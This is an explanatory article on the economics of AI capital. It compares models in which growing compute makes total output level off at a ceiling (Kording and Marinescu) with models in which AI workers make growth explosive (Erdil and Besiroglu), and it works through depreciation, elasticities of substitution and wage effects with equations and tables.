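# Exponential growth of AI capital and what it implies for intelligence output and total output

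## AI capital, intelligence output and the equations that connect them

AI capital is the computing equipment that trains and runs artificial intelligence, mostly specialised chips, plus the servers that hold them. Like a truck or a loom, it is capital because it is a durable good that helps to produce other goods. But it is growing unusually fast. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) puts the growth of all US capital input at 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

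Economists and AI researchers have tried to estimate how exponential growth in AI capital affects total output, which is measured in practice by gross domestic product (GDP). Their estimates range from a gain of less than one percent over a decade to growth without historical precedent. Much of the disagreement is about which numbers to put into a small set of shared equations. Kording, a neuroscientist, and Marinescu, a labour economist, wrote their paper partly to shift the debate from outcomes to those numbers.

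### Stocks, flows and doubling times

The AI capital stock is the equipment in existence at a given moment, net of what has worn out or become obsolete. Capital expenditure, or capex, is what firms spend in a period on equipment and buildings. It is a flow, and it feeds the stock by a simple rule:

K(next year) = (1 − δ) × K(this year) + investment

Here K is the stock and δ is depreciation, the share of the stock lost each year. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) sets δ at 25% for AI equipment, which corresponds to a useful life of four years, and at 7% for other capital. At 25%, firms must replace a quarter of their AI equipment each year to keep the stock constant. *The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) builds a growth model around this need for replacement.

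The estimated size of the initial stock also depends on δ. Five US technology firms (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) spent $155 billion on capex in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this spending exactly replaced what wore out, so at 25% depreciation the stock was 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. At 10% depreciation, the same spending would imply a stock of $1,550 billion. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses the 10% rate for AI capital.

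Dividing the rule by K shows what governs the growth of the stock:

growth rate of K = investment / K − δ

If investment grows faster than the stock, the ratio on the right rises, and the stock's growth rate rises with it until the two grow at the same rate. The table shows a hypothetical case with δ at 25%. Investment starts at replacement level, doubles every year for five years, and then slows to 20% growth.

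| Year | Investment | Growth of investment | Stock at year's end | Growth of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0% | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 50 | 100% | 125 | 25% |
| 3 | 100 | 100% | 194 | 55% |
| 4 | 200 | 100% | 345 | 78% |
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 659 | 91% |
| 6 | 800 | 100% | 1,294 | 96% |
| 7 | 960 | 20% | 1,931 | 49% |
| 8 | 1,152 | 20% | 2,600 | 35% |
| 9 | 1,382 | 20% | 3,332 | 28% |

Growth in the stock takes about four years to catch up with growth in investment during the boom, and after the slowdown the stock keeps growing faster than investment for several more years. Once both grow at a steady rate g, the stock at the start of a year equals investment / (g + δ). *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* uses this formula to estimate a starting stock for 2013, then applies the rule year by year to reach about $950 billion in 2020.

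The same lag appears with real spending. Capex at the five firms rose 69% in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter report forecasts of a further 98% rise in 2026. Applying the rule to their figures, starting from $620 billion, gives a stock that grows only 30% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. These numbers are rough because the capex totals also include warehouses and offices. The stock can also outgrow the flow for a while after the flow's growth slows sharply. Epoch AI estimates such a slowdown in newly sold computing power, from roughly 6-fold growth in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since.

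Writers on AI often quote doubling times instead of growth rates. A quantity that multiplies by a factor f each year doubles every 12 × ln 2 / ln f months, so 2.5-fold annual growth means doubling every 9 months. An earlier Epoch AI trend, fitted to chip sales since 2022, gave 3.3-fold growth, or doubling every 7 months. This two-month difference has a large effect over five years, as 3.3-fold annual growth compounds to about 390-fold and 2.5-fold growth to about 98-fold. US capital as a whole grows 3.4% a year and takes about 21 years to double.

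### Three units for the same equipment

Those dollar and computing-power figures cannot be compared directly, because the same pile of chips grows at different rates in different units.

AI capital can be measured in dollars, as in company accounts, or in computing power, usually in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many as the H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

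Suppose a data centre replaces 1,000 H100s with 1,000 B200s, from Nvidia's next generation. At the prices Epoch AI uses, $25,000 per H100 and $37,000 per B200, the dollar value of its chips rises by 48%, while its capacity in H100-equivalents rises to about two and a half times what it was.

The whole market shows the same gap. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates of chip spending add up to about $120 billion for 2024 and $196 billion for 2025, in constant dollars, a rise of 63%. The average dollar bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024. Together, these increases mean that the computing power purchased rose about 3.1-fold. Performance per dollar rose unusually fast that year as a new chip generation took over; the trend since 2023 is 49% a year.

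Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found the same thing over decades. They divided US investment in computers by the price of computing power, added up the results over time with an allowance for depreciation, and concluded that the falling price accounts for almost all of the growth in the stock. They also argue that measuring the stock in a unit tied to what the machines can do is more defensible than measuring it in money. That seems right for questions about output, but dollars are still the better unit for asking what the build-out costs and who can finance it.

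Depreciation also depends on the unit used to measure capital. A three-year-old chip that still runs performs as many operations as it did when new, so it hasn't depreciated in H100-equivalents, but its dollar value has fallen a lot because newer hardware does the same work for less money. If performance per dollar improves 49% in a year, about $16,800 of new hardware can do the work of a $25,000 chip, so the old chip loses about a third of its value even without wear.

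H100-equivalents are also an imperfect measure, because they are based on specification sheets, while real performance also depends on memory and the links between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, capacity for agentic inference (running AI agents) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Sales figures also overstate how many chips are in use. Assuming a three-month lag between sale and operation, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold were running at the end of 2025.

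The third unit is effective compute, which Kording and Marinescu define as hardware computing power multiplied by the rate at which owners use it and by the efficiency of the algorithms. If researchers find a way to get the same result from half the operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. It therefore usually grows fastest of the three units. It is also the hardest to measure, because an algorithmic improvement may help a lot with one task and hardly at all with another. Douglas and Verstyuk leave algorithms out of the capital stock and treat them as technical progress that makes capital more productive. The two conventions can give very different growth rates of "AI capital" for the same economy.

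### Intelligence output and physical output

Kording and Marinescu divide the economy into two sectors. The intelligence sector covers tasks that people or AI can do from anywhere, purely by processing information. The physical sector covers tasks that need bodies, machines or presence in a particular place. In their example of teaching, preparing lesson plans and materials belongs to the intelligence sector, and AI can do it. Managing a classroom and running hands-on activities belong to the physical sector because the teacher has to be there, however much thinking the work takes. The same is true of surgery and live courtroom advocacy. Most jobs include tasks from both sectors.

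The intelligence side is large. Kording and Marinescu cite an estimate that 60% of workers could telework at the height of the COVID-19 pandemic, which roughly indicates how much work can be done from anywhere.

Intelligence output, I, is the quantity of work that people and AI capital produce in the intelligence sector, such as documents drafted, code written and images examined. It differs from the sector's revenue, which is quantity times price. Kording and Marinescu report that the price of having AI do a given task, such as generating text, halves roughly every six months. At that rate, the price falls to a quarter of its initial level in a year. If AI firms' revenue doubled over the same year, the quantity of work would have grown eightfold.

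More AI capital raises intelligence output, which in turn raises total output, Y. The gain in total output from another unit of AI capital is the product of these two effects, so it can shrink if either effect weakens. Extra computing power may yield little extra intelligence output, or extra intelligence output may be of little use to an economy short of physical output.

### Complements and substitutes

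For the second step, most of the models here use a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Kording and Marinescu write it as

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

P is physical output, and τ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the physical sector. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input replaces the other. It is easier to interpret when converted to the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If the price of one input rises 1% relative to the other, buyers reduce its quantity relative to the other by about σ percent. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, such as recipes and cooks, and more of one adds little without more of the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, such as video calls and business trips. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, the textbook standard.

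The next table shows total output as intelligence output rises a thousandfold, with physical output fixed at 1 and both sectors weighted equally. The intelligence sector's share of income is in brackets. The elasticities are illustrative, not estimates.

| Intelligence output | σ = 0.5 (complements) | σ = 1 | σ = 2 (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 (50%) | 1.00 (50%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| 10 | 1.82 (9%) | 3.16 (50%) | 4.33 (76%) |
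| 100 | 1.98 (1%) | 10.0 (50%) | 30.3 (91%) |
| 1,000 | 2.00 (0.1%) | 31.6 (50%) | 266 (97%) |

A thousandfold rise in intelligence only doubles total output if the two sectors are complements, but multiplies it by 266 if they are substitutes. The columns differ only in σ, which is why much of the dispute is about its value. Nobody has measured σ well for these two sectors.

An elasticity of substitution applies to a particular pair of inputs. AI can substitute for a human translator while translation as a whole remains a complement to shipping. In the economists Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, for example, capital and labour are perfect substitutes within each task, but the tasks are complements, combined by a CES function.

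### From growth in an input to growth in output

Over short periods there is a simpler rule. Each input adds its income share multiplied by its growth rate:

growth of Y = (share of P × growth of P) + (share of I × growth of I)

Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector at roughly 3% of output before the current boom. If its output rose 50% in a year while nothing else changed, total output would rise by about 1.5%. This calculation weights growth by share because in competitive markets an input earns what it contributes at the margin, so its income measures how much output depends on it. The weights can therefore be estimated from data. Douglas and Verstyuk, for instance, use payroll data to estimate capital's share at about 0.45 for the US economy and 0.20 for research and development organisations.

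The same rule applies to AI capital directly, using the share of income that goes to the owners of the equipment. That share is calculated from amounts of money, but the growth rate must be that of the quantity of AI capital, because growth in dollars would miss most of the change in that quantity.

For large changes the rule needs care, because the share moves. In the CES function the ratio of the two sectors' incomes is

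share of I / share of P = ((1 − τ) / τ) × (I / P)^ρ

With complements, ρ is negative and the intelligence sector's share shrinks as its output grows, because the price of intelligence falls by more than the quantity rises; with substitutes, ρ is positive and the share grows. If the share stayed at its initial 50%, a tenfold rise in intelligence would multiply total output by 3.16, as in the middle column of the table. The multiple would instead be 1.82 if the sectors were complements and 4.33 if they were substitutes. A small share today is therefore weak evidence about the long run unless one also knows σ.

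### Four views

Kording and Marinescu treat intelligence and physical output as complements, so they expect total output to level off as AI capital grows unless physical output grows too. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, argue that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would dramatically raise the growth rate itself. Daron Acemoglu expects a small effect. In 2024 he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. Wachter and Wachter infer a larger gain from firms' spending, and estimate that it will add between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030.

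## The view that output rises to a ceiling

Kording and Marinescu's claim that total output levels off as AI capital grows follows from three equations: one for the intelligence sector, one for the physical sector, and one that combines them.

### The three equations

The intelligence sector uses AI capital, K_I, and workers, L_I. AI does a share α of the sector's tasks and people do the rest:

I = [α^(1−r) × K_I^r + (1 − α)^(1−r) × L_I^r]^(θ/r)

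The exponents on α come from adding up the contributions of individual tasks. Suppose the sector consists of many small tasks, such as writing a text or making a table, and firms spread their AI capital evenly over the automated ones. Each automated task then gets K_I / α units. Adding up a share α of tasks that each contribute (K_I / α)^r gives α^(1−r) × K_I^r, and the same steps give the term for labour. The parameter r sets how easily one intelligence task replaces another, just as ρ does for the two sectors. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) derived this form for a whole economy whose tasks are complements. Kording and Marinescu apply it to the intelligence sector alone and treat the tasks there as substitutes.

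The model also includes an exponent θ, the returns to scale in intelligence. If AI capital and labour both double, intelligence output rises by a factor of 2^θ, which is 1.92 at the baseline value of θ, 0.94.

The equation holds only while AI capital is abundant, in the sense that

K_I / L_I > α / (1 − α)

AI capital is abundant when each automated task has more of it than each remaining task has labour. When it is not abundant, firms do better to put some people back on tasks that machines can already do. Korinek and Suh show that labour and capital are then perfect substitutes at the margin, and automating more tasks adds nothing to output. Kording and Marinescu assume abundance throughout.

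The physical sector has its own capital, K_P (ovens, trucks, buildings), and its own workers, L_P:

P = [a × K_P^ρ + (1 − a) × L_P^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight on physical capital is a. The formula has no automated share because, in the model, replacing people with machines in this sector is never profitable. The exponent could differ from the one that joins the two sectors, but the baseline sets them equal, so ρ stands for both. Workers move freely between the sectors until wages are the same in both.

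The last equation is the CES function from the previous section:

Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The gains from more AI capital diminish if θ is below 1 or ρ is below 0. Only a negative ρ produces a ceiling. When θ is below 1, intelligence output grows more slowly but still without limit.

### Why only AI capital grows

Kording and Marinescu measure K_I as effective compute, partly because the price of AI work falls for several reasons at once. The cost of computing hardware halves about every two years, and its energy efficiency improves roughly a hundredfold per decade. Better algorithms cut the cost of AI work further, but a measure of the chip stock alone would not include their contribution.

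The other inputs grow much more slowly. The US population grows by less than 1% a year, and the rise in years of schooling has slowed. Total US capital input grew 2.9% in 2024. Even robots, the most obvious candidate for a faster-growing physical input, are getting cheaper only slowly. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, halving about every 13 years, and the decline is slowing. Körding and Marinescu, in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, add that manufacturing projects worth more than $100 million take 25.6 months on average to complete.

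The paper calls these inputs "essentially stationary" relative to AI, and its simulations hold them fixed. That is a fair approximation over five years, because capital growing at 3% a year gains 16% while a stock that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold. Over twenty years, capital growing at 3% a year gains about 80%, so holding it fixed is harder to justify.

### The evidence for saturation

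Kording and Marinescu use the term "intelligence saturation" to mean that total output levels off as intelligence grows while physical output stays fixed. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording gives the example of a baseball batter. Predicting the path of the ball takes a lot of computation, so a batter with a better brain would hit more balls, but some balls would still be out of reach, and muscles can contract only so fast. Kording applies the same reasoning to all effectors, a term from robotics for physical things that change the world, such as an arm or the shovel of an excavator. Intelligence reduces the waste in how people use an effector, so more intelligence adds nothing once no waste is left.

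This argument is persuasive when the shovel is fixed, but less clearly so for an economy, where intelligence can also design a better shovel. We therefore need evidence to judge whether it holds there.

Computing is the closest precedent. Information technology added at most one percentage point to annual growth at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s, in the United States and across the rich countries of the OECD, even though computing power grew exponentially throughout. This is consistent with saturation, but also with computing being a small input. An input that earns 3% of income and grows 35% a year adds about one percentage point to growth whatever the elasticity of substitution. A sharper test is how computers' share of income changed as their quantity rose. A falling share would suggest that computers and other inputs are complements, and a rising share that they are substitutes. The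 paper gives no figures on that.

Diminishing returns are more directly visible in research. The number of researchers keeps rising, but research productivity falls by 8–10% a year across fields, so it halves every seven or eight years. Kording and Marinescu stress that medical research productivity has been falling since at least the 1980s, even though medical researchers had ever more computing power. They also report that patents in computing and electronics are an exception and have become more innovative since the 1980s. The general decline fits their view, but it doesn't show that physical limits are the cause. Researchers may have made the easiest discoveries first, in which case more laboratories wouldn't help much either.

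Their evidence about individuals is weaker because it covers only the narrow range of human ability, and it is hard to extrapolate from that to a thousandfold rise in computing power. The psychologist Lewis Terman followed children with IQs above 140 for decades and found that they did reasonably well in life but mostly not spectacularly. His team had also tested and turned away two future Nobel laureates. Among the top 3% of earners, cognitive ability falls slightly as pay rises.

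Evidence on the early effects of generative AI is the most relevant but goes out of date fastest. Experiments on particular jobs found productivity gains of 15–56%, while studies of whole economies found much less. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI and linked their answers to payroll records. Two years after the launch of ChatGPT, it could rule out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. But earnings and hours don't measure output, and 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved for other tasks at work.

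Kording and Marinescu cite a survey from late 2024 in which generative AI saved 1.4% of all work hours in the United States. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming report 2.17% from the same survey for the second quarter of 2026, so savings across the economy grew by about half in a year and a half and don't seem to have plateaued. According to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, 39.2% of employed adults were using generative AI for work by then. Dividing the 2.17% by this share gives savings of about 5.5% of hours per user, against 5.4% in the 2024 survey. Nearly all of the increase therefore seems to have come from more people using AI rather than larger savings per person, despite large improvements in the models.

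This may be the best evidence for saturation so far. It is far from conclusive, because late adopters may have less use for AI than early adopters, and because respondents estimate their own savings.

### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose AI does every intelligence task, so that α = 1. All workers then move to the physical sector, and the intelligence equation shrinks to I = K_I^θ. Total output becomes

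Y = [τ × P^ρ + (1 − τ) × K_I^(θρ)]^(1/ρ)

When the sectors are complements, ρ is negative, so K_I^(θρ) is 1 divided by a positive power of K_I. As AI capital grows, that term goes to zero, and what remains is

Y → [τ × P^ρ]^(1/ρ) = P × τ^(1/ρ)

The limit depends on physical output, on the weight τ of the physical sector, and on σ through ρ = 1 − 1/σ. It doesn't depend on θ, which only affects how quickly the economy approaches the limit.

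In the baseline, σ is 0.6, so ρ is about −0.67 and 1/ρ is −1.5. Physical capital is 1.38, labour is 1, and the weight a on physical capital is 0.7, which together give a physical output of 1.24. With τ = 0.2, the ceiling is 1.24 × 0.2^(−1.5), or about 13.9. Putting the same numbers into the full equation gives

Y = [0.173 + 0.8 × K_I^(−0.627)]^(−1.5)

At the baseline stock of 9, the second term in the brackets is 0.202, a little larger than the first. Each doubling of AI capital multiplies the second term by 0.65 and leaves the first unchanged.

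| Doublings | AI capital | Total output | Share of ceiling | Intelligence sector's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 4.4 | 31% | 54% |
| 1 | 18 | 6.0 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 36 | 7.6 | 55% | 33% |
| 3 | 72 | 9.2 | 66% | 24% |
| 5 | 288 | 11.5 | 83% | 12% |
| 10 | 9,216 | 13.6 | 98% | 1.5% |
| No limit | ∞ | 13.9 | 100% | 0% |

The first doubling raises output by 37% and the tenth by about 1%. By then the intelligence sector produces hundreds of times as much as at the start but earns almost nothing, because the price of intelligence has collapsed.

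Output can rise a lot before it reaches the ceiling, which is more than three times the output in the table's first row. If AI capital doubled every six months, the economy would go from the first row to ten doublings in five years, with output growing an average of 26% a year. At one doubling every two years, the same rise would take twenty years and growth would average about 6% a year, which would still be a historic boom for a rich country.

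Today's economy is probably even further from the ceiling, because the first row already assumes that AI does every intelligence task. Kording and Marinescu suggest, as a rough guide, that computers had automated about 14% of these tasks by 2018, based on the fall in routine jobs' share of cognitive jobs from 49% in 1976–1989 to about 35% in 2018. With α at 14% and AI capital still at 9, their equations give an output of about 2.3, a sixth of the ceiling.

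The ceiling also rises in proportion to physical output. An economy in which physical production grows slowly would therefore end up growing slowly at a much higher level of output.

### Estimates and illustrations

Most of the baseline numbers come from somewhere, but none comes from a measurement of the thing it stands for.

| Parameter | Baseline | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| σ, between the two sectors | 0.6 | Substitution between capital and labour in US manufacturing |
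| θ, returns to scale in intelligence | 0.94 | Returns to scale in professional services |
| Elasticity between intelligence tasks | 2.2 | Substitution between similar physical goods |
| Physical capital | 1.38 | 4.6 units per physical worker, with 30% of workers in physical jobs |
| a, weight on physical capital | 0.7 | Chosen as an illustration |
| τ, weight on physical output | 0.2 | Chosen as an illustration |
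| AI capital | 9 | Chosen so that AI is abundant |

The value of σ matters most. Lacking a direct measurement, Kording and Marinescu use the manufacturing figure, arguing that capital resembles a physical input and labour an intelligence input. The resemblance is loose, since factory workers also lift and assemble things and factory capital includes computers. The figure also describes how firms responded to fairly modest changes in costs, so applying it to a thousandfold rise in one input is a long extrapolation. They have some further support for θ, because AI models' performance improves less than proportionally with computing power, but the value 0.94 describes consultancies and law firms.

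They chose the two weights, a and τ, to illustrate a path on which wages rise and then fall, so the ceiling of 13.9 is also an illustration. Their sensitivity tests vary τ from 0.1 to 0.35. At 0.1, the ceiling rises to 39, about seven times the output with full automation and the baseline AI stock. At 0.35, it drops to 6, less than twice that output. Changing σ can matter far more. At 0.9, the highest value they test, the formula gives a ceiling of about two million times physical output, which is too high to have any noticeable effect on the economy.

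So the model establishes that complementarity implies a limit. It gives hardly any information about where the limit is.

### Robots and the boundary between the sectors

One reader of Kording's essay objected that robots may be held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, not by their hardware. If so, better AI would speed up robotics, and physical output would no longer be the slow input.

Kording and Marinescu write that if robots could replace people at scale, one could relabel the two sectors of their model as a "machine domain" and a "human domain". The human domain would contain tasks that remain too expensive to automate or that regulation reserves for people, and the equations would stay the same. They think machines are unlikely to replace all labour, given the cost of complex robots.

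The relabelling preserves the equations but changes the numbers in them. A human domain containing only the leftovers would probably have a much smaller weight than today's physical sector, and a smaller τ means a higher ceiling. Human labour would be the slow-growing input, while factories and vehicles would join the fast-growing inputs. Output would still have a ceiling as long as the leftovers were essential, but it could be so high that the economy behaved for decades as if there were none.

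*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) divides the inputs differently. Its production function also combines physical capital and cognitive input as complements, but it counts computing hardware and robots as physical capital, and either a person or an AI system can operate each machine. Human work enters only as cognition. The potential bottleneck is therefore machines, which people and robots can build more of, whereas Kording and Marinescu's physical sector also needs human physical labor. Both models assume that the inputs are complements, so their agreement isn't independent evidence that they are.

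### What happens to wages

Most of the paper's simulations are about wages, because the model has a clear mechanism for them. Kording and Marinescu separate automation, in which AI takes over more tasks (a higher α), from growth in AI capital (a higher K_I). When AI is abundant, both raise output, but automation also pushes workers out of the intelligence sector.

The paper first holds AI capital at 9 and raises α, the share of intelligence tasks done by AI, from 0 to 1. Automation raises intelligence output, which makes physical work more valuable, but it also crowds more workers into the physical sector, where they share the same buildings and equipment. In the baseline, the higher value of physical work outweighs the crowding until late in the process, so the wage rises from about 0.65 with no automation to 0.87 when AI does 40% of intelligence tasks, then falls to 0.70 when AI does all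 of them. The paper describes this rise and fall as a possibility, not a prediction, because it depends on parameters that nobody knows well. With twice as much physical capital, wages rise faster at first and reach a higher peak.

They then let AI capital grow both during and after automation, assuming that AI takes five years to take over every intelligence task. They keep physical capital and total labour fixed.

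| AI capital doubles every | σ | Wages during the five years | Wages afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly | Level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly, without a fall | Continue towards the same limit |
| 24 months | 1.33 | Rise, then fall | Rise slowly, without a limit |

With complements, growth in AI capital removes the late fall in wages. Each addition to the stock makes physical work more valuable, and this outweighs the crowding even at the slower pace. After full automation, the baseline wage equals 0.06 × Y^(5/3). It rises faster than output because income shifts towards the physical sector, where all the workers now are. Labour's share of total income rises from 16% in the first row of the output table to 35% at the ceiling.

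The faster AI capital grows, the sooner wages stop rising. If AI capital starts at 9 and doubles every six months, it doubles ten times in the five years before automation is complete, and the wage in year five is 96% of its long-run maximum. If it doubles every 24 months, it doubles two and a half times in those five years, and the wage reaches 44% of that maximum. Marinescu told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that growth in wages and output would in this case hit "a strict plateau".

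When σ is 1.33, the sectors are substitutes. Virtual services can replace some of what physical workers sell, just as displaced workers are moving into physical jobs, so wages fall before automation is complete. In the long run, workers benefit from the lack of a ceiling on output. After full automation, ten doublings from the baseline stock would bring total output to about 2,500, compared with 13.6 when σ is 0.6. Kording and Marinescu conclude that substitutability hurts workers during the transition but eventually helps them, provided that AI capital keeps growing and some physical work still needs people.

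Kording and Marinescu justify the six-month doubling time in these simulations by analogy with the six-month halving in the price of AI work, rather than by estimating how fast the AI capital stock grows. A price can halve without the stock doubling. If spending on AI capital stayed constant while the price of effective compute halved every six months, purchases would double every six months, and the stock would eventually double at that rate too. With spending rising, as it has been, the stock would grow faster. The price trend is also uncertain. A halving every six months is a fourfold fall per year, but *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer on two mathematics tests fell by a factor of 3.2 to 24.5 per year.

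The pace is slower when measured by chip sales, at least before accounting for better algorithms. Newly sold computing power doubles about every nine months, and at that rate ten doublings would take seven and a half years instead of five.

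## The view that AI capital makes growth much faster

Labor earns most of the income in a modern economy, but it is the one major input that investment cannot increase. Firms can spend extra revenue on more trucks and buildings, but the population grows no faster as a result. If AI could do people's jobs, this limit would disappear. Firms could expand their workforce by buying AI capital, which would raise output, and part of that output would buy more AI capital.

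Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, argue that a similar loop ran through most of human history. When food limited the population, better technology fed more people, more people had more ideas, and growth gradually sped up. The loop broke around 1900, when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI workers could restore it. If AI becomes able to do nearly all human work, Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of "explosive growth" this century at about even, meaning that world output rises at least 30% above its previous peak in a single year.

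### An economy that buys its workers

Their simplest model keeps technology constant, so any extra growth comes from accumulation alone. Output is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

L is the number of workers, human or AI, so the model measures AI capital in workers rather than in dollars or chips. K is all other capital, and A is productivity. Society saves a share s of its output. A fraction f of those savings buys AI workers at c dollars each, and the rest buys ordinary capital:

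change in L = s × f × Y / c − δ_L × L

change in K = s × (1 − f) × Y − δ_K × K

Long-run growth is fastest when f equals labour's exponent, 0.7. By then people are a negligible part of L, and AI workers and ordinary capital grow at the same rate as output:

g = 0.54 × A × s / c^0.7 − (0.7 × δ_L + 0.3 × δ_K)

If the cost of an AI worker and the level of technology stay constant, everything on the right-hand side is also constant, so growth is faster than today's but steady.

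To put a number on A, Erdil and Besiroglu use US figures for 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital. The first term becomes 1,262 × s / c^0.7. For the cost, they take an estimate that matching a human brain requires 10^15 operations per second, which at 2023 chip prices comes to about $15,000 per AI worker. With a saving rate of 20%, roughly what Western countries have managed historically,

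g = 1,262 × 0.20 / 15,000^0.7 = 0.30

That is 30% a year before depreciation, so output doubles every 2.3 years. Growth is this fast because AI workers are cheap. The average US worker in this calibration earns about $78,000 a year, so a $15,000 machine that does the same work pays for itself in ten weeks. The return falls as AI workers multiply, but it settles at about $1.50 of output a year for each dollar of AI workers and ordinary capital combined, compared with about $0.29 for each dollar of US capital in 2019. Saving a fifth of the $1.50 makes the combined stock grow 30% a year.

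The next table applies their formula to other costs, again with 20% saving and no depreciation.

| Assumption | Cost per AI worker | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Matching a brain takes ten times the computation | $150,000 | 6% |
| Each AI worker also needs a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7% |
| Cost includes three years of electricity | $37,500 | 16% |
| Baseline | $15,000 | 30% |
| Hardware prices halve twice | $3,750 | 79% |

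The electricity row arguably fits their definition better than the baseline does. They define c as spending on computing and electricity, but the baseline's $15,000 is close to the price per worker of the chip alone. By their figures, an H100 costs $30,000, or $60,000 with three years of electricity, and can run 1.6 AI workers. With electricity included, that is $37,500 per worker.

Depreciation also slows growth. Erdil and Besiroglu note that if capital depreciated by 30% a year, society would have to save 40% of output to keep growing at 30%. With the rates Wachter and Wachter use, 25% for AI equipment and 7% for other capital, baseline growth falls to about 10%. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the effect of investment delays as minor, but by their formula an average lag of two years between saving and having working equipment cuts growth from 30% to 21%.

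The model also assumes a Cobb–Douglas function, which lets AI workers produce output with very little equipment. In the baseline, each has about $6,400 of ordinary capital, compared with $389,000 per US worker in 2019. If labour and ordinary capital are instead complements with an elasticity of 0.6, the value Kording and Marinescu use between their two sectors, the model fitted to the same US data gives growth of about 14% before depreciation. Output still has no ceiling, because savings can buy more of both inputs. The two views therefore disagree more about whether the scarce input can be accumulated than about complementarity.

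### The tasks that remain

All of this assumes that an AI worker can do anything a person can. Aghion, Jones and Jones examine what happens when AI still can't do some tasks in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They build on the economist William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while services with slow productivity growth take up a larger share. Growth then depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

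In their model the economy combines many tasks with a CES function, and the tasks are complements. Capital does the automated tasks and people do the rest. Let u be the share of tasks that people still do. If capital becomes so plentiful that automated tasks no longer limit anything, output is higher than with no automation by a factor of

(1 / u)^(1 / (1 − σ))

Part of the gain comes from people moving from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. Output stays finite as long as u is above zero. This limit is similar to Kording and Marinescu's ceiling, but here the scarce input is human work.

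Aghion and colleagues then assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy approaches full automation, but it grows at a steady rate and labour continues to earn about two-thirds of income. They argue that this could explain why two centuries of automation haven't produced accelerating growth.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same formula in their reply. They point out that the multiple is enormous for plausible values of u and σ, so an economy that quickly automated most tasks would grow explosively on the way to its limit.

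| Tasks left to people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 102 |
| 10% | 32 | 100 | 2,150 |
| 5% | 89 | 400 | 21,700 |

They consider 0.7 a realistic value for σ and 5–10% a realistic share for tasks that people would value only if a person did them. With these values, output would rise by three to four orders of magnitude, about as much as world output has grown since the Industrial Revolution.

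The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how fast machines will take over tasks. With σ at 0.5, cutting the human share of tasks to 10% multiplies output by 100. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, reaching that share takes 230 years and output grows 2% a year. If it takes 20 years, output grows an average of 26% a year.

The large multiples also require a lot of AI capital. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if AI supplied only nine times as much work as people do now, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. By their conversion, the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 could run about 26 million AI workers, one for every seven US workers in their calibration. The gain is also smaller if displaced workers can't move to the remaining tasks. With 10% of tasks left and σ at 0.5, output would rise tenfold instead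 of a hundredfold if none of them moved.

### Whether the list of tasks ends

In Korinek and Suh's model, the same disagreement depends on whether the complexity of human tasks has an upper limit. They measure a task's complexity by how much computation a machine needs to perform it, and assume that the complexity of the hardest task machines can perform grows exponentially. Some tasks always remain beyond machines if there is no upper limit, but if there is one, perhaps because the brain has finite computing power, machines can perform every human task by a definite date.

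Growth in their simulations depends heavily on this. In the business-as-usual case, the list never ends and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. With σ at 0.5, output grows about 2% a year. In the other main cases, full automation arrives after 20 years or after five. Capital and labour then become interchangeable, output is proportional to their sum, and growth settles at 18% a year. Wages collapse to what the equivalent capital earns.

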